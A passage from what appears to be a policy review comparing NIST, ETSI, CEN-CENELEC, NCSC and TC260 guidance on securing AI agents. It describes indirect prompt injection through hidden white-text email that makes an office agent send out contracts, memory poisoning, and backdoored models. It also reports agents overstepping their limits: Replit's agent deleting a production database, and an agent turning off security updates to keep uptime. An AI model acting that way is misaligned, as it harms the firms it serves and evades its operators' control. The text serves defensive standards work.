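The Technology Policy Institute (2026) surveyed the replies. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, well above what agents achieved at the time. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST has also published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues.

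### Control incidents: harm that nobody ordered

The objection from Anthropic and Microsoft concerns a definition in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. The guide defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or a security policy. When Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, it used access the company had given it. The deletion might count as a breach of policy, but the definition was clearly written with intruders in mind.

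In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA introduced a separate term for such cases, "SI control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

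SI stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST's publications were using in autumn 2026 where earlier ones had "AI". The agencies describe an SI agent in almost the same words as the January request used for an AI agent, so the new term does not indicate a new class of system here.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which come from the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which happen to a system or to information. The agencies treat a prompt injection as an instruction. Because the attacker told the agent to send the contracts, their theft is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. The Replit deletion would probably be a control incident.

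If an agent under test breaks into another company's computers without being told to, the event is a control incident for the agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. Control incidents don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

The press report *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) calls the agencies' subject "rogue AI agent incidents", a looser term. OWASP's category of Rogue Agents (ASI10) is broader than a control incident because it includes agents that depart from their purpose after an attack. A company that counted its "rogue agents" under both schemes would get different totals.

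The definition is also hard to apply early in an investigation. For example, a log may show an agent sending contracts to an unfamiliar address. If an investigator finds instructions hidden in white text in an email, the case is an attack. Otherwise, it may be a control incident, or the investigator may have missed something. The agencies tell organisations to collect and keep evidence, but the first classification will often be provisional.

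There is also no common scale for the severity of incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA name factors that affect severity, such as the action taken and the effect on outside systems, and advise each organisation to set up its own scoring. As a result, two laboratories may rate the same incident differently. The agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say some practices may suit deployers. They set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. For example, they recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list, and designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's settings.

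In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), Parnes (2026) argues that what appears to be this document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document's ten practices do include coordinating with affected parties, and another part recommends a channel for outsiders to report harm. But the practices are voluntary and most are for the organisation running the agent, so a company that suffers the damage has to rely largely on that organisation's cooperation.

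NIST uses "incident" more broadly elsewhere. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST notice dated 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, traced the work to the government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response procedures. NIST's next steps include updating SP 800-61.

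### Agent identity, control overlays and the draft successor

Several other NIST projects address problems that a list of attacks leaves out, including identity. When the office agent sends mail through the manager's account, the mail server cannot distinguish the agent's messages from the manager's. A firm needs a way to identify the agent, verify that identity (authentication), and decide what the agent may do (authorization).

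CDO Magazine's *NCCoE Targets Agentic AI Risks in 2026 Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026) reported in February that NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, planned to study all three. By October the work had reached the stage of design principles. On 27 October, Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST blog series on the subject. A blog post is not binding, but it can indicate what later guidance will contain.

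Another project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), starts from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system, for example by selecting the relevant controls and adding detail. The project treats single-agent and multi-agent systems separately. This makes sense because once the office agent passes invoices to a payment agent, the firm also has to protect the messages between them.

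NIST (2026) put the overlays on the agenda of a January 2026 workshop, which was mainly about the Cyber AI Profile. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and NIST (2025) took comments on a preliminary draft from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. In February 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents, alongside research on their security and identity.

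A draft replacement for the March 2025 taxonomy, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), came out on 9 November 2026 as SP 2400-102. All five authors, including Vassilev, worked on the 2025 edition. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with a new index of such attacks. The draft still sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Comments close on 18 December, so the 2025 edition was still the latest final version in early December.

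### The joint guidance and MITRE ATLAS

On 1 May 2026, CISA announced joint guidance on careful adoption of agents. Two of its six authors are American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and NIST is not among the six. A Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), followed in July.

The guidance's five risk groups (privilege, design and configuration, behavioural, structural, and accountability) cover threats to an agent, vulnerabilities within it and risks from its own behaviour, so they apply even when there is no attacker. The uptime agent fits under behavioural risks. The stolen contracts could go under privilege risks because the agent had access to the whole mailbox, a fact that NIST's axes do not record.

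The guidance is also more cautious than NIST's documents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping repetitive tasks that have little value. Using the office agent, which reads contracts and passes on invoices for payment, would go against this advice.

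MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are steps such as gaining access or stealing data that an attacker takes towards a goal. It also includes case studies. A security team can use ATLAS to describe an attack as a sequence of steps, whereas NIST's taxonomy classifies the attack as a whole. The Technology Policy Institute found that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, in reply to NIST's request, proposed extending ATLAS and creating a shared database of AI vulnerabilities.

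### The cost of separate documents

According to NIST's agenda, a single panel at the January workshop covered eight NIST projects on AI and cybersecurity. Separate documents cover threats, controls, identity and incidents, and these documents differ in scope. The table applies three of them to a case with an attacker and a case without one.

| NIST document | Stolen contracts | Database deleted by Replit's agent |
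|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, March 2025 | Privacy compromise through indirect prompt injection | Outside the scope |
| Request for information, January 2026 | Hostile data | Uncompromised model that does harm |
| Key practices, October 2026 | Not a control incident | Probably a control incident |

A firm dealing with the stolen contracts would have to combine several documents. It could identify the attack from the taxonomy, look for controls in SP 800-53, and consult the identity work to help decide whose login the agent should use. It would turn to SP 800-61 for its response, because the October practices concern a different kind of incident.

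The taxonomy and the October practices also use different codes. The taxonomy lists the attack as NISTAML.039, while the October practices put the advice to limit an agent's access under PR.AA-05, a code taken from the Cybersecurity Framework. The first code refers to an attack and the second to a security outcome, so a firm needs a crosswalk to match them. A large bank can pay someone to build one, but a firm with a single office agent probably can't.

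It makes sense to list threats and controls separately because the same control often works against many threats. Limiting the office agent's access reduces the damage from a stranger's email, a poisoned model and a misaligned one, so a combined list would have to repeat that advice for each. Attacks also change faster than controls, and separate lists let NIST revise its taxonomy without changing the control catalogue that federal agencies already use for all their systems. An overlay then lets those agencies add agents to procedures they know. The readers also differ, since a laboratory testing a new model has little use for advice on office logins.

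The same people also work on several of the documents, which should help keep them consistent. Hamin is an author of the summary of replies and both editions of the taxonomy. Peter Cihon was the contact for the request for information and worked on the summary and the May incident workshop.

These arguments are weaker for incidents. An engineer choosing controls has time to consult three documents, but a team whose agent is sending out files needs to know quickly which procedure to follow and whom to notify. The team may not yet know whether there is an attacker. The planned update of SP 800-61 would be a sensible place for a common first procedure, in which the team contains the damage before working out who instructed the agent.

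## ETSI and CEN-CENELEC: requirements sorted by life-cycle stage and legal duty

Europe has two main documents on AI cybersecurity. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished standard that arranges requirements by life-cycle stage. CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026) is a draft. It takes its list of attacks from the EU's AI Act and should eventually help companies show that they comply with the Act. Neither document covers agents in much detail, although many of the requirements apply to them.

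### From a British code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the British government published in January 2025 and planned to take to ETSI as the basis for a standard. In April, ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025, with the same numbers of principles and provisions.

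The wording of the early principles hardly changed. For example, under the specification, companies were to document "potential" AI security risks before creating a system, and the standard changes "potential" to "associated". The definition of end-users still contains a phrase from the British original, "the voluntary Code", without explaining what it is.

The change in status was larger. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Companies still don't have to follow the standard, but one that claims to must meet the "shall" provisions that apply to it, because ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

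### Five phases and the people responsible

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 |
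| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. The division into stages is fairly loose, since the plan for handling incidents is listed under development even though a company would use it after release.

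Agents don't fit the life-cycle phases well because they keep changing after deployment. If a firm connects its office agent to a new travel site, ETSI requires the firm to consider the new risks, because provision 5.1.3-1.1 applies to any new setting at any stage. But if the agent saves a stranger's sentence to its memory, only the general provisions on monitoring would apply, because nobody has changed a setting.

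ETSI assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control access to the data it needs. In the office example, the companies that built the model and the agent are developers. The firm is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the agent. Whoever manages access to the shared drive is a data custodian. The office manager is an end-user, whose only direct duty is to help protect sensitive data. The travel site has no role of its own, so the firm has to check it as an external provider.

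Unlike the OWASP and NIST lists, ETSI names the responsible party, which is especially useful for problems that nobody can fix. Under provision 5.1.3-2, developers who cannot resolve a threat must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) applies this to an app that summarizes documents. The developer warns operators that hidden instructions could manipulate the app, and the operators can then add checks on PDF files. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, such warnings will be a permanent part of running an agent. They are less useful to end-users, who can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

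### Threats as examples

ETSI organizes the standard around what companies should do and mentions attacks mostly as examples. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and recommends that they consider attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data. Model inversion uses the model's outputs to infer sensitive information about that data, and membership inference tests whether a particular record was in it. None of these attacks requires the model to be part of an agent.

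The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that make AI different from other software, but no provision names it. It does fit ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand such attacks. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will do so, and ETSI accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain despite controls. A reasonable reading is that companies must design systems to resist these attacks and plan for the ones that succeed.

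ETSI refers readers to other bodies for fuller lists of attacks. It cites the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project from the Top 10 lists, for ten of the 13 principles, MITRE ATLAS for five and NIST's taxonomy for one. Companies don't have to consult any of these to conform to the standard. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition came out nine months before the standard. ETSI could not have cited OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which came out the day after the standard was adopted.

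Like NIST's separate catalogue of controls, the requirements don't have to change whenever someone invents a new attack. But a firm could work through all 72 provisions without considering poisoned memory, because nothing in the text would remind it to.

### The provisions that reach an agent

The standard does not define an agent. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. An agent fits this definition because its model decides what to do, but the list of outputs does not include actions. Actions appear only in a note to another definition, as something that can follow a prediction.

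Provision 5.1.2-6 on permissions is the most relevant to agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risks of those permissions. A firm that followed this rule might let the office agent read the inbox and one folder but not the whole shared drive, which would limit what a stranger could steal. However, the provision doesn't cover what the agent may decide alone. If the agent's job includes forwarding documents, it needs permission to send them, and the stranger can exploit that permission by email. Under OWASP's principle of least agency, the firm would also consider whether a person should approve each message to a new address.

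Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risks of superfluous functions. ETSI's example is a model that can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. This resembles OWASP's "excessive functionality", but ETSI's wording concerns functions of the model, so an email tool that can send as well as read is more clearly a matter of permissions.

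The provisions on human oversight (5.1.4) are weaker than their title suggests. Developers and operators *should* build in ways for people to oversee the system, and developers *should* make its outputs easy to assess. A firm has to provide technical measures for oversight only if it relies on oversight to reduce risk. ETSI does not require anyone to approve an action before the agent takes it. The emphasis on outputs suits a chatbot, whose answer a person can read before using it, but an agent may already have sent the mail by the time the office manager reads its report.

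Under the supply-chain provisions (5.2.3), companies must follow secure processes for obtaining software, justify any use of poorly documented components, and rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. They must also tell end-users before updating a model. These rules work best for components that a developer chooses in advance. But an agent may find an external tool while it is running, and the tool's owner can rewrite the tool's description after the evaluation. The company's duty to check external components (5.1.2-4) still applies, but ETSI doesn't explain how to check a component that can change after it has been evaluated.

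The logging provisions (5.4.2) require operators to record the actions of the system and its users. After the theft of the contracts, these records could show which files the agent opened and where it sent them. ETSI recommends, but does not require, analysing the logs for anomalies and security breaches. This analysis could miss the theft, because the agent would be using its usual account to do something it often does. ETSI also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where that would help, and watching for gradual changes in behaviour, which might reveal a poisoned memory.

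### Agents in the implementation guide

ETSI published TR 104 128 in May 2025 to help companies apply TS 104 223. It addresses agents more directly than that standard does. It defines "agentic systems" as AI systems that can start and carry out actions autonomously, often by interacting with other systems. It also defines "excessive agency" as a system's capability to decide or act beyond its intended scope. OWASP's definition of the same term overlaps with this one but differs from it, describing the weakness that lets a bad output cause damage.

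The guide discusses agents mainly under the provision on permissions. ETSI warns that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them, which may lead to unauthorised access or stolen data. It advises companies to consider every state the model could be in, including unexpected ones, and to ask what would happen if the model used its connections in the wrong order. It also suggests that they could list all the model's connections and permissions and ask a security specialist what harm these could do. Doing this for the office agent would probably reveal the danger of combining strangers' mail, private files and the ability to send messages.

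The guide's four recurring scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to a large model, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. None is built around an agent. The chatbot comes closest when it controls an outside service such as a booking system. ETSI suggests rating indirect prompt injection as a high risk for an app used in recruitment but a low one for an app that summarises internal documents. That is sensible if people inside the organisation wrote all the documents, but in the office example a supplier may have written some of the files on the shared drive.

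The guide has no taxonomy for agents either. ETSI lists common threats, including prompt injection and excessive agency, and refers readers to OWASP, MITRE and NIST for complete taxonomies. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 050, defines common terms for AI in the context of security, according to Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI (*Polish presidency AI workshop*, 2025).

### Agent threats without a name

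EN 304 223 does not name several of OWASP's agent risks, including memory poisoning. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into *training* datasets, so the definition does not cover a false note in an agent's memory. The recommendation that operators be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1) would help repair the memory, but only if someone noticed the false note.

The standard also has no provision specifically on messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, or people who trust an agent's explanation too readily. Its general requirements cover parts of these problems. For example, the rule on permissions applies to both the office agent and the payment agent because they are systems that interact, but it would not require the payment agent to check who wrote an instruction.

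The ETSI standard does not name misalignment either, but its requirements are not limited to attacks. Systems must withstand "AI system failure", and operators should check their logs for unexpected behaviour. These provisions would cover the agent that turns off security updates to maximise uptime, which NIST's 2025 taxonomy excludes.

ETSI's requirements also leave a gap when a firm retires an agent. The firm must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (5.5.1-2), which should include the agent's notes, but ETSI doesn't mention closing the accounts the agent used. An attacker could still use a forgotten login to get into the mailbox.

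### The attacks in Article 15(5)

The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, starts from the AI Act, which places its heaviest product requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to filter job applications. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack or weakness. The draft's scope repeats this list almost word for word.

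| Item in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Example for an agent that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | False hiring records teach the model to prefer one college |
| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates a pre-trained component | The developer builds on a model with a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An input makes the model err | Small changes to a scanned certificate make the model misread a grade |
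| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts protected information | An applicant gets the agent to reveal its hidden scoring rules |
| Model flaws | The model itself has an exploitable weakness | An applicant finds a phrase that always raises the score |

Prompt injection is not among the five items listed in the Act. The CEN and CENELEC draft partly fills this gap by defining direct and indirect prompt injection and adding a clause on threats to generative AI. Its contents page shows that each of the five items has separate subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. The clause on generative AI has no subsections and appears to take up about a page. Length is a crude measure, but the draft offers much less structure for prompt injection, the attack that matters most to agents.

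The contract theft fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection exactly, but it is harder to place among the Act's own terms. The draft defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on a specific input, which is broad enough to include the theft. The theft is less clearly a confidentiality attack, even though documents were stolen, because that definition focuses on secrets of the AI system itself, such as its training data, parameters and hidden instructions. These are only examples, however, so a generous reading could include the firm's contracts.

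CEN and CENELEC also define data poisoning more broadly than ETSI. Their definition includes poisoning of data that a system uses while operating or retrieving information, so it probably covers a false note in an agent's memory. A company that reports "no data poisoning" would therefore have to name the document whose definition it used.

### How the draft works

The draft takes a provider through a sequence of steps. For the agent that screens job applicants, the sequence might run as follows:

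1. Describe the relevant circumstances, including the fact that the agent reads CVs from strangers.
2. Identify vulnerabilities, such as the model's inability to separate a CV from an instruction.
3. Identify threats that could use them, such as an applicant who hides a command in white text.
4. Decide which risks matter for this use.
5. Choose measures, test them and document the results.

CEN and CENELEC keep to the first section's distinction between threats, vulnerabilities and risks more closely than most guidance does. However, they use "control" only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack, such as restrictions on what a deceived agent can do. Other documents would also use the term for measures that prevent the attack.

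If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is probably unavoidable for prompt injection, since no complete defence exists. It also means that two providers could satisfy the same clause with defences of very different strength.

The draft covers less than ETSI's standard in two ways that matter for agents. It concerns attacks by third parties, so an agent that deletes a database on its own is outside its main purpose. It also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. That could exclude the settings of an agent's mail account, although excessive access is one of the main reasons a hijacked agent does damage. CEN and CENELEC intend companies to use the draft with other standards under the Act, and those may cover what it leaves out.

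### Status of the draft and the new dates

CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18282 to public enquiry on 15 May 2026. The enquiry closed in mid-July; DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the last day in Germany. The draft carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional, temporary measure that lets standards supporting the AI Act skip this vote if the enquiry result is positive. If they skip it, they will address comments in the next version. The Lithuanian catalogue entry for prEN 18282 still lists a formal vote among the remaining stages. If the draft skips the vote, its brief treatment of generative AI could enter the first edition unchanged, even if reviewers objected to it.

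The legal deadline has also moved. High-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before that deadline. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the duties now apply from these dates:

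- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I

As of early December 2026, Article 15(5) therefore did not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The delay gives CEN and CENELEC about a year to finish the standard before the first deadline, though companies also need time to apply it.

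### A European Standard is not always a harmonised standard

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, and prEN 18282 is meant to become one, but they relate to the AI Act differently. The European Commission requested the CEN-CENELEC work on prEN 18282, and an annex to the draft relates its clauses to the Act's requirements. The finished standard will become a harmonised standard, which carries a legal presumption of conformity, only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

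EN 304 223 has no such link. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company whose agent screens job applicants could meet all of ETSI's provisions and still not be presumed to comply with Article 15(5) of the AI Act. Its threat analysis, logs and test results could still help to show compliance in other ways. ETSI notes that its developers can be "providers" under the Act, and its operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers assessment against EN 304 223.

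The office agent would probably not be high-risk if it only sorted mail and passed on invoices. Its owner could apply CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, voluntarily, but ETSI's standard is the more natural choice because it covers AI systems of every risk level. ETSI's standard is also free, while DIN sells the draft from €149.80.

### The British advice of August 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice specifically about agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as interim practical advice for organisations that build or run agents. The NCSC's advice is a blog post and does not have the status of a standard.

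The NCSC starts with how much autonomy an agent needs, which EN 304 223 does not address directly. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes three levels: the agent only suggests actions, acts with a person's approval at each step, or acts entirely alone. More autonomy calls for stronger controls. The organisation then examines what could go wrong in the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services.

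The advice is also more specific about containing an agent. Mascellino reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends running agents in a sandbox, which restricts what software can reach, and blocking network connections by default. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. Organisations should be able to stop an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. EN 304 223 requires an incident plan but has no provision specifically on stopping a running system.

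A list of permitted network connections might not stop the contract theft, because an office agent needs access to the mail server. A proxy that inspects email could block messages to unknown addresses. Giving the agent a separate identity would not prevent the theft, but it would let investigators distinguish the agent's messages from the manager's. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards inside the model, and notes that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox.

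In their joint guidance of May 2026, the NCSC and its partners advised using agents only for low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's accompanying advice to "start small" and plan for failure. The August post differs in tone and is more useful to organisations that have already given agents considerable freedom. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the agency is working with partners on formal guidance to replace the post.

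## TC260: risks sorted by source and by stage of use

TC260's general framework for AI sorts risks by source, while its guidance on agents is organized by stage, from choosing and installing an agent to using and retiring it. As of early December 2026, all these documents were either voluntary or unfinished. The most important unfinished one is the mandatory standard for agent applications, due at the end of 2027.

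### Three sources of risk

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The first edition divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second edition, released on 15 September 2025, added a third class for AI's wider effects on society and the environment.

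| Source of the risk | What it covers | Example from an office with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Faults in algorithms and data | The model cannot separate a stranger's email from its orders |
| Application | Harm that arises when people use AI | The agent sends the firm's contracts to a stranger |
| Derivative | Effects of large-scale use, such as lost jobs, energy use and amplified bias | Firms replace office staff with agents |

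Framework 2.0 did not list the risks of agents separately, so they fell under these general classes. The theft of the contracts belongs in two of them, because the weakness is in the model but the damage comes from the way the firm uses it. This split can help divide the work, since the developer can make the model harder to fool and the firm can limit what the agent may send. It is less helpful for counting incidents, because one incident can fall into two classes, as with OWASP's overlapping entries.

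TC260's framework sorts risks by source, so it can include risks that involve no attacker. The agent that turns off security updates to maximise uptime fits this framework, but NIST's 2025 taxonomy excludes that case.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, regard Framework 2.0 as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Both concerns became more pressing in 2026, when a free, open-source agent spread quickly in China.

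Framework 2.0 also reorganized TC260's practical advice. The first edition addressed each party separately, but the second follows the life cycle of an AI system. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps and is closer to how companies develop products. But readers have to work out which advice applies to them. ETSI's standard also arranges its provisions by stage, but it avoids this problem by naming who must carry out each one.

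### Five grades of risk

The second edition introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor considers where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

An office agent that sorts one firm's mail might get a low or moderate TC260 grade. It would probably get a higher one if the firm ran a power grid, or if the same product served a million firms. OWASP's AIVSS score would not reflect the larger number of users, because that is not one of its ten agent factors. AIVSS rates a flaw in a particular agent, while TC260's grades are for deciding how much governance a use of AI needs.

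The three criteria leave a lot to judgment. Two assessors could easily disagree about an agent's "level of intelligence", or about how to weigh a very capable agent with few users against a simple one with many. In 2025, TC260 was looking for experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, which could settle some of these questions.

### Framework 3.0 and its appendix on agents

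TC260 released the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration's announcement, describes the main steps as unchanged: classify the risks, respond to them with technology, and govern them by broader measures. The three classes of risk also remain. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is in Chinese and English. Its English contents list calls the third class "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese word is the same in both, so the two terms refer to one category.

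The main change concerns agents. In the preface, TC260 says AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and warns that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also says AI systems might improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the new edition in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview. Wen pointed out that it lists the risks of agents separately, along with those of embodied AI such as robots. Wen explained that earlier digital technology mostly carried things from the physical world into the virtual one, while an agent's actions can now affect the physical world.

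A separate appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, three times as many as the appendix on grading. Agents therefore appear in the document both as a source of risk and as a kind of system with its own management process.

The practical advice now covers four stages: developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. Each stage mostly concerns one party, so a firm with an office agent could probably leave model and algorithm development to its supplier and start with the other three.

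The framework is not law. Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, and suggested that following it could also earn customers' trust. A standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance published the framework, although China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government".

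TC260 also lists risks that China does not yet test for routinely. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new edition, cites Wang Zhiwei of the cyberspace authorities' data and technology centre, which helped write the framework. Wang said China still needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

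### OpenClaw and the industry alliance's guide

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a language model to a computer and to outside tools. It can run system commands, open files and control a web browser. China's AI industry alliance, AIIA (2026), called OpenClaw the year's phenomenon among open-source agents. Citing data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, AIIA also called it the most active agent framework in the world.

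Chinese AI companies and cloud providers soon offered hosted services and versions that customers could install with one click. Banks, manufacturers and government bodies began trials. According to AIIA, they usually ran these on private systems, isolated from the internet and with as few permissions as possible.

This kind of agent makes the white-text email more dangerous. The office agent could only misuse the mail and file tools that the firm had connected, but an agent that can run system commands might install a program or erase a disk. There may also be no supplier to choose safe settings. Someone who downloads the program and gives it full access to a laptop makes the decisions that a firm's security staff would normally make.

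AIIA responded with a guide to the risks of deploying OpenClaw and similar agents. The alliance released it at its 17th meeting, as gmt8press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026) reported on 10 April. The guide is for providers and users of such agents. It covers deployment, use and taking the agent offline, and includes a self-inspection checklist.

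AIIA found growing problems with permissions, tool calls, settings and long-term maintenance. It also named session isolation, which means keeping information from one conversation or task out of another. For example, if an office agent served both payroll and sales, poor isolation could reveal salaries to a salesperson. Under the guide's three principles, an agent's operations should be trustworthy, its permissions controllable and its risks traceable.

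The drafters included Tencent's cloud company and a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Cloud providers know where deployments go wrong, but they also gain when more firms deploy agents. This may help explain why AIIA wrote about making deployment safe rather than advising firms to wait.

OpenClaw also influenced government policy. 环球网's *经济热点快评|为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?*, a commentary on the government's May 2026 policy on agents, cites OpenClaw as a reason the government acted when it did. The program had shown that agents could carry out tasks on their own, but also that people could induce them to launch cyberattacks. TC260 had already published its draft guidance on 31 March, before the alliance's guide came out. The timing suggests that OpenClaw made TC260's work more urgent too, though its guidance covers agents in general.

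### The practice guide on deployment and use

TC260's secretariat can publish a practice guide much faster than the committee can produce a national standard. In its January 2026 draft of a practice guide on AI applications, the secretariat describes such guides as technical documents that explain standards and give practical advice on laws, current issues and incidents. It released the draft of its guide on deploying and using agents on 31 March, closed comments on 15 April and published the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, which uses an older English name for TC260.

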